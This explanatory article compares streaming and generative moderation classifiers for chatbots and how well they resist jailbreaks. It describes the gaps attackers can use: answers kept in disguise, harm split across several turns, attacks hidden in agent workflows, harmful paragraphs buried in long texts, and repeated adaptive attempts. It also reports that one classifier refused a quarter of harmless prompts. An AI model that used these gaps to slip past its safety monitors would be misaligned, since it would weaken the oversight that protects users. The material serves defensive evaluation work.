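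With reasoning on, the Qwen judge still classified more than a quarter of the answers as unsafe. Qwen3Guard-Stream had also been slower to detect harm in reasoning traces in the team's timing test. However, an unsafe final answer doesn't necessarily mean that Qwen3Guard-Stream missed the harm, because the chatbot may have failed all five attempts to repair the answer.

With reasoning on, training the chatbot worked clearly better than CARE. However, the trained chatbot had an advantage because its training prompts came from WildJailbreak's training set and contained the same kinds of disguise as the test prompts. An operator could also use both methods.

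The Qwen team gives no refusal rate for CARE and no separate result for the 210 harmless prompts, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. The harmless prompts can't account for the improvement in safety. Even if the percentages cover all 2,210 prompts and every answer to a harmless prompt was safe, the share of safe answers to the harmful ones still rose from 42% to 84% with reasoning off. But CARE could have interrupted many harmless answers without affecting these figures. Rated quality rose from 58.1 to 67.8 with reasoning on, which suggests that CARE didn't simply replace answers with refusals. This evidence is indirect, because a judge may also prefer a polite refusal to a harmful answer.

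In Wang and colleagues' FreoStream tests with GPT-4o, their retrained version of Qwen3Guard-Stream stopped more attacks than the original, but without the verifier it caused unnecessary refusals on more than a quarter of the harmless prompts.

### When the answer is disguised too

Checking the answer works only if the harm is visible there. A user can ask the chatbot to keep up the disguise in its reply, so that only someone who knows how to read it sees the harmful meaning. A token-level classifier then has no openly harmful passage to detect. Qwen3Guard-Stream's training makes detection harder still, because a prefix counts as harmful only if a language model labels it harmful as it stands. A generative classifier can at least look for a pattern across the whole answer, but we would need to test both designs on disguised answers to know whether this helps.

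Harm can also be spread over several turns, as when five individually acceptable answers together amount to a harmful procedure. Qwen3Guard-Gen receives the whole conversation but is instructed to judge only the last message. HaloGuard 2.0 judges one response together with its prompt, and Lenin and colleagues say they want to work on conversation-level scoring. Changing how either design outputs a verdict would not solve this, because both lack a definition of harm that covers more than one message.

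The closest evidence comes from software agents, which use tools to complete tasks in many steps. Kasundra and colleagues built an internal set of 4,326 agent workflows, most of them containing an attack in the instructions, the reasoning or the data passed to a tool. Qwen3Guard-Gen in strict mode caught 25% of the unsafe workflows and AprielGuard caught 77%, each with a false positive rate of 2%. Both are generative classifiers, but AprielGuard's training data included agent workflows, so the gap suggests that training on long, multi-step material matters more here than the form of the verdict. ServiceNow built both AprielGuard and the test, which probably adds to AprielGuard's lead.

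Harmful content can be hard to detect in a long text even when it isn't disguised. On 282 documents and conversations of up to 32,000 tokens, AprielGuard caught 96% of the harmful ones when it answered directly and 78% when it reasoned first. The explanation it writes may cover the main subject of the text and omit a single harmful paragraph, although Kasundra and colleagues don't investigate the cause.

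### Attacks adapted to the moderation model

A fixed test set measures how often a model fails on average, but an attacker needs only one success. If a moderation model catches 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker has a 64% chance of getting through at least once in 20 tries and a 92% chance in 50. Real attempts aren't independent, so the chance is higher for an attacker who learns from each failure and lower for one who repeats the same idea.

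The developers make no strong claims about resistance to jailbreaks. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* says that malicious users may get past the model by rewording or obscuring a request or manipulating its context, and that performance may fall under sophisticated, targeted attacks. It also says that Qwen3Guard-Stream may be less robust than the generative form on ambiguous phrases early in an answer, and may produce more false positives and false negatives on unfamiliar text and in low-resource languages. AprielGuard scores high on fixed test sets, but Kasundra and colleagues list resistance to new and adaptive attacks as future work.

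Lenin and colleagues report that an earlier HaloGuard model could miss harmful content that followed an opening refusal or a long stretch of harmless text. They addressed the first problem with training examples and the second by scoring both ends of a long response, but this still leaves the middle of a very long response unchecked.

They also attack their own models every week with both the prompt and response classifiers on. For each attack that succeeds, they record which classifier should have stopped it, and they add the new failures to later training data. Such records would suit a comparison of the two designs because they separate disguised requests that the prompt classifier should have caught from harmful answers that the response classifier missed. The comparison would need the same attackers and equal effort against each design, since a model will look robust if nobody has tried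 hard to defeat it.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a streaming system built to resist jailbreaks. The title of the 2025 paper on them refers to thousands of hours of red-teaming. According to Lenin and colleagues, the output classifier scores every token of an answer and stops the chatbot when the estimated harm crosses a threshold. Its training data comes from a written list of permitted and restricted content, and it learns to predict the label of the complete response from each prefix. This training, unlike Qwen3Guard-Stream's, rewards reacting to a harmless-looking opening if such openings usually lead to harm. Reacting early helps against attackers, but it carries the same risk for safe answers as StreamGuard's forecasts. The classifier protects a commercial chatbot and its weights aren't public, so other teams can't run it by itself on the test sets they use for Qwen3Guard-Stream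 and HaloGuard 2.0.
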